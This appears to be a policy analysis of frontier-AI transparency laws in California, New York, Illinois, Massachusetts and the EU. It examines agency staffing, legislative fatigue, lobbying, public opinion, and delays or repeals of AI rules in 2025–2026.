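The department's budget request also describes the job more broadly than the statute does. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's April agenda, the department expects to assess the "technical and social impacts and risks" of frontier models to California's residents. Under the act, its task is to assess recent evidence and recommend definitions. If the department did study social impacts every year, it would be doing more than the act assigns it, without new authority. But agencies have a reason to describe their work broadly when they ask for money, and one manager with some consultants can't study much of this.

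An early draft of SB 1047, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have created a larger institution, a fee-funded division in the same department. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings.

### Newsom's executive order

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. Part of it only brought forward powers he had signed into law nine days earlier. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and finish key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early.

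The rest of the order asked for advice on changing the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four ideas that the agency had to consider:

- placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies to carry out regular audits;
- having verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a tested means of shutting models down, or "kill switch";
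- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face hack.

According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order imposed none of these on developers. Its immediate effect was to speed up existing work and start a study.

The agency had to consult Cal OES on that study, which is the most promising sign of a stepping stone in the agencies' record so far. Cal OES staff can see the confidential filings, so they could have told the agency what the filings did or didn't show, but there is no public evidence of whether they did.

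But the order's ideas did not depend on the filings. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the vetoed SB 1047 already included outside audits and a kill switch, and attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after the hacks. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts he appointed, had proposed with Jack Clark in 2019 that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The experts' recommendation that California license its auditors is close to that proposal, so she could have made it without the filings.

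The experts and agencies also went beyond the order. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they recommended cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. At a Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

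The 48-hour deadline is the most likely of these to reflect Cal OES's experience, because its staff would know whether reports arrive too late to be useful. But New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours, so the idea of a shorter deadline could have come from those states instead.

If the Legislature adopted the recommendations, Cal OES's role would change more than any other agency's. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, reports that the state could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

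That would be a new power under a new law, and it would turn an office that receives reports into one that investigates accidents. The duty to lift each order would also modestly protect against a ratchet, although it wouldn't limit the growth of the statute itself. For now, these are only recommendations and have not themselves added to Cal OES's powers, and its two proposed posts were proposed before the order.

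### Choices that remain open in California

Ziosi and her co-authors name three choices California still faces as it implements SB 53: which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. They expect early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risk "for years to come".

Only the Legislature can change which companies are covered. No agency has a general power to decide how detailed a framework must be, though the Attorney General could influence this through the cases he brings. Cal OES can decide on its own how to triage incidents, so wider practice is most likely to appear there first. For example, it might group reports by type of failure and tell developers about a pattern, or it might just log and file each one.

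The paper recommends a "trust but verify" approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but SB 53 doesn't go that far. It lets Cal OES make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's own, if they are at least roughly as strict. The paper also says that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

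### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet handled any frameworks or incident reports. Unlike Cal OES, it can write binding rules for developers. New York could therefore strengthen its requirements without another legislative vote, and an observer who counted only bills would miss the change.

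The department's regulation of financial companies suggests how this might happen. In 2017 it required them to maintain cybersecurity programs and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In 2023, after years of receiving reports and investigating breaches, it added independent audits for the largest companies and a 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments. It also raised the size limits for exemptions, so that more small companies were exempt from many of the duties. The department thus moved from disclosure towards verification while reducing the burden on some companies, roughly as the stepping-stone account predicts. But it has less power over AI developers, because they don't need its licence to operate, as banks and insurers do.

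The New York office's rules may be better evidence than its size. The act lets the department recover its costs from large developers, so the office could grow without competing for tax revenue each year. Legislators wouldn't have to defend that growth, which would make it easier to sustain after the reason for it had gone. But like other New York agencies, the department must publish a justification for most regulations it proposes and take public comments. Those justifications are the best place to look for references to filings.

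### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office is much larger than its counterparts in the American states, with more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission. That figure isn't directly comparable with California's eleven proposed posts, because the AI Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. A better figure to track is the size of its units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, which do most of the work that resembles California's. The office's spending on supervision is also hard to separate out, since much of its money comes from the Commission's general administrative budget and a wider digital programme.

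In July 2025, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission released the Code of Practice, guidelines on which companies the rules cover, and a template for summarising training data. All three were needed to make duties in the 2024 act workable, so they are weak evidence of whether Europe's law is a stepping stone, a substitute or a ratchet.

Two other powers will be more revealing, because the Commission has discretion over how to use them. It can change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk without passing a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office must decide how to respond. If the office examined a model after an alert and then revised its guidance, that would be good evidence of learning. Raising the threshold because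 the models just above it had proved harmless would be even better evidence, since a ratchet rarely loosens the rules.

### How to read staffing figures

An agency on the stepping-stone path needs technical staff who analyse filings and pass on what they find. On the substitute path, it might have a portal, a confidentiality policy and no one assigned to read the filings. On the ratchet path, staff and budgets would grow even if the filings were few and reassuring. Headcount alone can't distinguish these paths, because two good engineers might read more risk assessments than ten lawyers.

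Staff numbers are more useful when compared with workload. Suppose that by 2028 Cal OES had grown from two people reading 20 summaries to four people reading 60. Its staff would have doubled, but each person would have 15 summaries to read instead of 10. A critic of regulation could call this a growing bureaucracy even though each summary would get less attention.

Budget requests may reveal the workload even though the filings are secret. The Department of Technology supported a recent request for its procurement team by reporting that cases had risen from 318 to 514 in three years. If Cal OES asks for more staff, it may have to say how many reports it receives. A request based on a growing number of near misses would fit the idea that the law is a stepping stone, while one based only on the growing importance of AI would fit a ratchet better, particularly after a year with few reports.

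None of this applies to the posts California has proposed so far. Any new agency or program starts from zero, and even a law meant to achieve nothing needs staff to handle its filings. The governor proposed all eleven posts in his January 2026 budget, days after SB 53 took effect, so they can't be a response to what the filings showed. The next increase will be hard to interpret too, because SB 813, AB 1405 and the Hugging Face hack all create work for the same agencies. A cut after several quiet years would be more informative, provided the state wasn't cutting everything else at the same time.

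## Legislative fatigue and public demand for further rules

Agencies gain stronger powers only if legislators are willing to grant them. Legislative fatigue, the reluctance to return to a subject after a recent law, is the most direct way for a transparency law to become a substitute for further rules. People usually infer fatigue from a year with little legislative activity on the subject, which is a sign of it only if similar states without a transparency law were more active, because legislators also neglect subjects on which they have never passed a law.

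### How to measure fatigue

An observer counts frontier-safety bills, which aim to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models. For each state and session, the observer records how many of these bills legislators introduced, how many got a committee hearing, and how many passed one or both chambers. The observer then compares the state's record before and after its transparency law, and checks whether states without such a law changed in the same way over the same period. This check helps to account for national influences, such as an election year or a frightening news story.

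Hearings are probably the most sensitive of these counts. Any member can introduce a bill, so a few enthusiasts can keep introductions high in a legislature that has lost interest. But a committee chair who schedules a hearing has less time for other bills.

Counting rules matter when the numbers are this small. Identical bills in the two chambers should count once. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains, and many bills from 2025 carried over into 2026. An observer should count such a bill as introduced in 2025 but record its hearings and votes under the year they took place.

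Lawmakers' statements are also evidence if they say that existing law already deals with the matter. Other reasons for not legislating need separate codes. Senator Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which is a reason to wait that should lose its force as evidence arrives. Other politicians point to Congress. *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (NewBostonPost, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts governor called for federal regulation in September. Politicians who point to Congress may still support state action, though. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that state senator Barry Finegold wanted AI to be a federal priority but thought states should step in with safeguards.

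Even without legislative fatigue, a state will have some years in which no frontier AI bill gets a hearing. Suppose a state keen on regulating AI hears one such bill a year on average, and the bills arrive at random. The chance of a year with none is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of two such years in a row is 14%. Chance is very unlikely to produce two such years in each of three states (about 0.2%), but a shared cause other than fatigue, such as federal pressure, still could.

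### Bill counts from 2023 to 2026

Nobody publishes a count that fits this definition. The available totals mostly cover AI in general, from deepfakes to insurance. MultiState, a government-relations firm, counts every AI-related bill. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) and *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) both quote the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), but the second covers only private-sector bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how companies develop or deploy AI. Engine, which published *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), is an advocacy group for startups. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports a count of enacted laws by New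 York University's Center on Technology Policy.

| What was counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced (MultiState) | Under 200 | Over 600 | 1,200 | – |
| AI bills introduced (NCSL, in Free State Foundation) | – | – | Over 1,000 | Over 800 by March |
| AI bills introduced (Engine) | – | – | – | Over 1,500 |
| Private-sector AI bills introduced (NCSL, in Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) | 86 | – | 589 | – |
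| Bills that could affect private-sector AI (Future of Privacy Forum) | – | – | 210 | – |
| AI laws enacted by 1 July (Babwah Brennen) | – | – | 121 | 109 |

The highest count of bills for 2025 is almost six times the lowest, so years can be compared reliably only within one row. Counts differ even for enacted laws. The law firm Goodwin (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 150 for 2025, while the New York University centre counted 159.

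State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than ever before, so as a whole they were not tired of AI. But they had enacted slightly fewer AI laws by July than a year earlier, and the number of states enacting any had fallen from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen thinks federal threats against state AI laws may have reduced the number of states, although he found no simple pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money a state had at stake. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 81% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 contained no mandates for private companies, so a legislature could pass ten such laws in a year and still be unwilling to discuss catastrophic risk.

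Frontier bills are a tiny part of these totals. The Future of Privacy Forum put 2.9% of the 2025 bills, or about six or seven, in its "frontier/foundation" category. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes AI safety as "only a handful of bills each session". The best list for 2026 is the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 3 March it had 13 active entries, in ten states, with provisions specifically on frontier, foundation or other general-purpose models. That category is wider than catastrophic risk, so the apparent rise from 2025 may not be real. Still, there is no sign of a national decline.

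Of those 13 entries, none came from California and one came from New York, the only two states that already had a transparency law. New York's entry was a broad bill that also covers automated decisions. One entry from two states is a higher rate than 12 from the other 48, so the difference between states isn't evidence of fatigue. It is fairer to compare California and New York with their own records in 2024 and 2025, when they wrote the bills that the other states copied. By March they were much less active than they had been in those years.

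However, the tracker omits SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills on AI auditors, which were law six months later.

### How frontier bills fared in five states

In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) describe California's SB 1047 as the first bill at any level of American government to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The bill dates from February 2024, so these states have at most three years of history to compare.

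| State | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 passed and vetoed; SB 53 enacted | SB 813 and AB 1405 enacted, with no duty on developers to hire an auditor |
| New York | RAISE Act passed, narrowed and signed | One broad bill with provisions on frontier models pending in March |
| Illinois | No frontier law | SB 315 enacted, with annual audits |
| Michigan | H.B. 4668, with annual audits, introduced | H.B. 4668 not close to passing in June |
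| Massachusetts | No frontier law | Senate passed frequent outside reviews; negotiations with the House continue |

Illinois is the usual counterexample to legislative fatigue. MultiState wrote that after the California and New York laws, the AI safety community had "seemed poised to take a year off from big political battles" and work on implementing SB 53. Illinois then passed a stronger law in May. This is good evidence that advocates had not given up, but not that legislatures stay willing to pass further rules after a transparency law, because Illinois didn't already have one. The 2027 session will be the first test of that in Illinois.

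MultiState's remark points to a kind of fatigue that the definition leaves out. A small advocacy group may not have the staff to advise officials on one law and campaign for another. If sponsors depend on such groups for drafting and witnesses, they could stop introducing bills even though legislators are still willing to hear them.

Michigan's bill, sponsored by Republican Sarah Lightner, had been pending for about a year when CSIS judged that it was not close to final approval. Michigan had no transparency law that could have made its legislators complacent, but many people would have blamed fatigue if the same bill had stalled in California.

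California and New York are therefore the only states where fatigue could have appeared in 2026. New York's silence is ambiguous, because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027 and legislators had a good reason to wait. They weren't tired of regulating AI in general, since the state Senate passed S 1169 in June, according to Engine. That bill would require independent audits of high-risk systems to combat discrimination.

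Within a year of SB 53, California's Legislature had passed two bills on auditing, and in November the governor recommended much stronger rules. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim of fatigue, that one mild law closes the subject for years.

The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that California's legislators might have done little more on frontier safety if nothing had gone wrong. Until the Hugging Face hack in July, they were mostly finishing work they had already begun. Both bills were introduced before SB 53 passed, and both leave audits voluntary. The governor's order and recommendations came only after the hack. Testing this claim would require a year without a major incident, so 2026 can't settle it.

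### The Massachusetts reviews

On 24 July the Massachusetts Senate approved a $575 million economic development package with AI rules attached (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules go further than any other state's. Outside organisations would evaluate each leading developer's frontier models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, and the findings would be public (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). The evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is, independently of the developer's own guidelines. The rules would also require an annual compliance check like the one in Illinois. The state couldn't use the findings to halt development, so the evaluations are a demanding form of verification, not a conduct standard.

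Massachusetts has no transparency law, so the vote fits the prediction that states without one will be more active, but it fits the other accounts too. The argument over the bill may show how a mild law in one state can limit a stronger one elsewhere. OpenAI opposes the reviews and wants states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months.

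Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in July that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois had "effectively become a national standard". A company can cite such a standard to argue against stricter rules. If that argument succeeded in Massachusetts, the existing laws would act as substitutes for further rules there, even if the state's legislators felt no fatigue.

The House and Senate have until 5 January 2027 to agree on the package, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). If the negotiators drop the 120-day reviews, keep an annual audit, and cite consistency with other states as the reason, that would be fairly good evidence for the substitute account. The evidence would be weaker if they gave no reason, because negotiators trade clauses in a large package for many purposes. If the whole package fails over something unrelated, such as the change to tax rebates that senators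 also attached, we will learn nothing about AI legislation.

### Competition from chatbots and child safety

Legislators may neglect frontier models because other AI topics take up their time. In the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 figures, chatbot bills (3.8%) were barely more common than frontier model bills. By July 2026, Babwah Brennen had counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, 14 of them enacted. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols".

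Crowding of this kind should affect states with or without a transparency law, whereas fatigue should affect only states that have one. Michigan looks more like a case of crowding. Its Senate passed a chatbot bill in April, according to Engine, while the frontier bill made little progress. The same complaint about priorities predates every transparency law. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, eight members of California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it focused on hypothetical risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination.

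California's 2026 session offers a little more evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots. He had signed SB 813 the day before. California's legislators therefore required audits for companion chatbots in the same year that they declined to require them for frontier models. They had legislated on both subjects a year earlier, yet they returned to companion chatbots with stronger rules. It therefore seems more likely that harm to children had more political force than that fatigue explains the difference.

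Interest in one topic can also help bills on the other. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that covered both catastrophic risk and harm to minors. A sponsor who can't get a hearing on bioweapons might get one for a bill that also protects children. This approach had not produced a frontier law in Nebraska, Tennessee or Utah by July. An observer should still count these bills under both topics, because counting them only as child-safety bills would give a false impression of fatigue.

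### Lobbying and campaign money

Fear of the industry's money would produce much the same silence among legislators as fatigue. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047. The New Republic later reported that leaders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had a new $100 million super PAC, a political committee with no limit on its election spending, to fight regulation. A legislator who sees that might drop a frontier AI bill and tell reporters that SB 53 already covers the subject, because that sounds better than admitting to fear.

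Timing and location help tell these explanations apart. Money should discourage sponsors everywhere, including in states with no transparency law, and especially sponsors who have strict bills or face difficult elections. Fatigue should also affect legislators in safe seats and begin when the law passes. Lobbying records would show which companies worked on a bill, but a threat can work without any spending, so a lack of records proves little.

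So far, the fate of bills has depended more closely on the industry's position than on whether a transparency law had already passed, though the record is short. Large companies broadly opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. New York cut its audit requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed, passed easily. In Massachusetts the two companies disagree. Anthropic called the Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and the outcome is uncertain.

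This doesn't prove that lobbying decides what passes. Companies may support bills that they expect to pass anyway, or that require what they already do. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and those closer to industry practice became law, but the same result would be expected if legislators chose undemanding bills without company influence. The Massachusetts Senate also approved its reviews despite OpenAI's objections, so one large company's opposition does not always prevent approval.

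Federal pressure is another possible explanation, besides fatigue, for why bills fail. Some Republican state leaders have cited President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws when blocking bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Like lobbying, federal pressure can stop bills in states that have never regulated frontier models.

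### Experiments on weak measures and strong ones

If passing a mild law reduces demand for a strict one, researchers should be able to produce the effect in an experiment. The closest studies come from environmental policy.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments that measured whether voters, activists and government officials in the United States still wanted government regulation after learning about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter public rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

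*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that support for a carbon tax was lower when people were also offered a nudge, a mild government policy that steers people without forcing them. The nudge enrolled households in green energy by default. The result came from six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. The paper attributes it to the nudge giving people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax.

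Werfel (2017) found something similar in Japan with more than 14,000 participants. People randomly assigned to report their own energy-saving actions became less likely to support a tax increase on carbon emissions. The treatment reminded people of their own behaviour, so the study doesn't replicate either experiment, but it suggests that a sense of progress can reduce demand for policy.

The effect is not universal. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found in *Moderating spillover* that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely hindered support for climate policy and could increase it. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) found in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* that countries with a national carbon price had adopted it late, after almost every other type of climate policy. This order would be odd if easy measures usually ended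 the demand for hard ones. However, a third factor, such as concern about the climate, may lead countries to adopt both, and the same problem affects comparisons between California and other states.

These results apply to AI only by imperfect analogy. Voluntary programmes resemble the safety frameworks that companies published before SB 53 more than they resemble SB 53 itself. But a transparency law covers every large developer, and Malhotra and his colleagues saw the strongest effect under that kind of full coverage. The main difference is that a transparency law, unlike a nudge, is supposed to reveal bad news about what it regulates. If the law made dangerous incidents public, it could increase demand for further rules even if its passage had reduced that demand.

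An experiment on AI could copy the design quite closely. Researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups and tell the first nothing about existing law. They would tell the second that the state already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the third would also learn that the Hugging Face hack probably didn't have to be reported. They would then ask everyone whether the state should require outside audits. If support fell in the second group and recovered in the third, that would suggest critics could undo the substitute effect by publicising the law's gaps. The researchers should include legislative staff among the participants and repeat the question some months later, because a brief effect wouldn't influence a legislative session.

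### Public opinion before and after the summer of 2026

The most prominent 2026 figure comes from an exit poll in November's congressional elections, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute a very similar result to NBC and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Both sources are probably citing the same poll, so the result should be counted only once.

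The mandate is much vaguer than that suggests, because the question joined AI with data centers, which many voters dislike for their effects on electricity bills, water and land. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. A voter who wanted to stop a nearby construction project would have given the same answer as one who wanted audits of frontier models or one who thought AI already had too many rules.

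An exit poll also can't show whether opinion changed over the summer. That would require the same pollster to have asked the same question in the spring and the autumn. Demand for regulation was high well before the hack. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in August 2024, no state had a transparency law for frontier models, and 58% of respondents were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. So a majority for stricter rules in late 2026 would not by itself show that the hack had increased demand. It also wouldn't prove that SB 53 had failed to satisfy people, since many of them have presumably never heard of it.

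The most useful series of polls would compare California with similar states that lack a transparency law. Pollsters would ask people whether they support specific duties, such as audits, and whether they think the state already requires them. If support for audits fell in California after January 2026 but not in the other states, and fell most among people who knew about SB 53, that would be good evidence that the law had reduced public demand for further rules.

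Legislative fatigue is different from a fall in public demand, because legislators have to choose which bills get a hearing, whereas survey respondents can support every policy on a list. A committee chair can block a popular bill with little political risk if voters care more about other things, and surveys usually measure what people favour better than how much they care. Officials took part in one of the crowding-out experiments, but they were answering a questionnaire and did not face lobbyists or a limited legislative calendar.

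Surveys are most useful alongside counts of legislative hearings. If both public demand and hearings fell in states with a transparency law, the theory that the law substitutes for further rules would explain both. If hearings fell while the public still wanted stricter rules, voters' satisfaction with the law could not explain the decline, and the first explanations to check would be lobbying, federal pressure and competition from other bills.

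## Rules delayed, narrowed, repealed or pre-empted

Lobbying and federal pressure can stop new bills and also undo rules that legislators have already passed. If transparency laws are ratchets, such reversals should be rare. Delays, cuts and repeals are therefore a much stronger test of the ratchet account than new duties are.

Under the two-directional test, a reversal suggests that legislators are learning only if it follows reassuring evidence. A reversal that follows lobbying or an election shows only that growth in regulation can be undone. Another common reason for reversals is that companies can't comply in time. This is evidence about a rule's burden, not the danger it addresses, so loosening a rule for this reason is only a modest sign of learning.

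Loosening a rule before it takes effect is weaker evidence against a ratchet than loosening one already in force. A ratchet works through the agencies, auditors and compliance departments that come to depend on a rule, and these hardly exist before the rule starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators loosen 30% of AI rules before they start if there is no ratchet and 20% if there is one. Each such case is then only 1.5 times as likely without a ratchet as with one. If the figures for rules already in force are 15% and 2%, each case is 7.5 times as likely without a ratchet. It would take about five independent cases of the first kind to give as much evidence as one of the second.

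### Five reversals

| Rule | What changed | Frontier transparency? | In force at the time? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed duties by 12 or 16 months | No | No | Implementation problems and regulatory burden |
| California SB 942 | AB 853 of October 2025 postponed the start by seven months | No | No | Technical feasibility |
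| Colorado AI Act | Milder replacement signed in May 2026 | No | No | Business opposition and lawsuits |
| New York RAISE Act | Release ban and outside evaluation removed | Yes | No | Industry opposition |
| California SB 53, whistleblower terms | Fewer people eligible, weaker safeguards | Yes | No | Unclear |

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Many of these duties would have started on 2 August. For systems listed by their use, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch, which found the rest of the relief more limited than expected. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the aims were to reduce the regulatory burden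 and address "acknowledged implementation challenges". The postponed duties had never applied, so they can't have produced any reassuring evidence.

The Omnibus left intact the duties on general-purpose models, Europe's closest equivalent to SB 53. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, records that the act rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions, which the National Law Review identifies as bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The act also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Coding the Omnibus as a single event, either deregulation or growth, would be half wrong, so each duty needs its own entry. The high-risk duties were postponed rather than repealed, and if they start in December 2027, Europe will only have paused their growth. A second postponement would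 be stronger evidence against the ratchet account.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) has a similar name to SB 53 but a different purpose. It requires providers of popular AI generators to offer a free tool for detecting AI-made content and to embed data about where the content came from. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that AB 853 delayed the act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Newsom signed AB 853 two weeks after SB 53, acknowledged that the act was hard to implement, and asked the Legislature to fix the technical problems before it took effect. AB 853 also added duties for large online platforms and for makers of cameras and other recording devices. Both those who think transparency laws act as ratchets and their critics can cite the bill, because it delayed the act while widening it.

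The clearest reversal is in Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed it once, to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

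Colorado moved down the four-level scale from a conduct standard to disclosure. This is good evidence that legislators can withdraw an AI obligation, at least before it takes effect. Nobody had yet had to comply with the old law, so the change is little evidence that legislators learn from reports. The disclosure law openly replaced a stricter one, although the stricter law's opponents had wanted to remove it anyway.

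The other two cases concern frontier transparency, but both laws were changed before they took effect. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that they would amend it. The changes removed the ban on releasing certain dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. CSIS found that the signed text also lacked the first version's requirement to have outsiders evaluate models.

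These amendments are more useful for judging the substitute account. New York ended up with a law very close to SB 53, which Newsom had signed less than three months before. SB 53 gave opponents of New York's stricter bill a milder text to propose instead, and let them argue that companies already had to follow it. If correspondence between the New York governor's office and the bill's sponsors showed that this argument was decisive, it would be strong evidence that one state's transparency law had displaced stronger rules in another. But the argument may have made no difference. SB 53 lost its own audit requirement in September 2025, when there was no earlier frontier law to copy, so opposition alone can be enough to weaken a bill.

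*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the same final round of amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. The final text protects only employees whose job covers safety risks. An engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts but may not cover a practice that is dangerous but legal. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended protecting contractors and former employees too, so California may undo part of this narrowing within two years.

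These cases show that AI rules can shrink, but they hardly test the claim that frontier transparency duties won't shrink once companies have started to comply. Neither California nor the EU had withdrawn such a duty by December 2026, but California's had applied for only eleven months and the EU's for sixteen.

### Federal pressure on state laws

Preemption could make a transparency law a literal substitute for stronger laws. If Congress required disclosure and barred the states from requiring more, the federal law would block stronger state laws even if people still wanted them.

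The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove state laws without offering a disclosure law to replace them. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules are deemed "onerous". In a framework dated 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC invited comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act would be void where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC says the agency has no power to preempt state law. None of these measures is a statute, and only Congress or the courts can displace SB 53.

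Federal pressure falls on mild laws as well as strict ones, so it isn't much evidence that mild laws substitute for strict ones. Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53 and would have required published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

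### What developers have asked for

Developers were already asking for a single national rule before any state had a frontier AI law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in exchange. That June, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard, which he said could supersede state laws. The two companies disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory, but both tied a national approach to ending state rules.

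Their positions have since changed. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. It was also backing several Californian bills that month and had recently asked the state to strengthen SB 53, so it wasn't telling states to wait for Congress. Yet in Massachusetts it argued that a stricter state law would only cause confusion. OpenAI seems to want one standard and not to mind much which government writes it, as long as no state goes much further.

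The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has been more consistent in asking for a single set of national rules. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. A law that set only a national minimum wouldn't create a harmonised approach, since states could still add their own duties.

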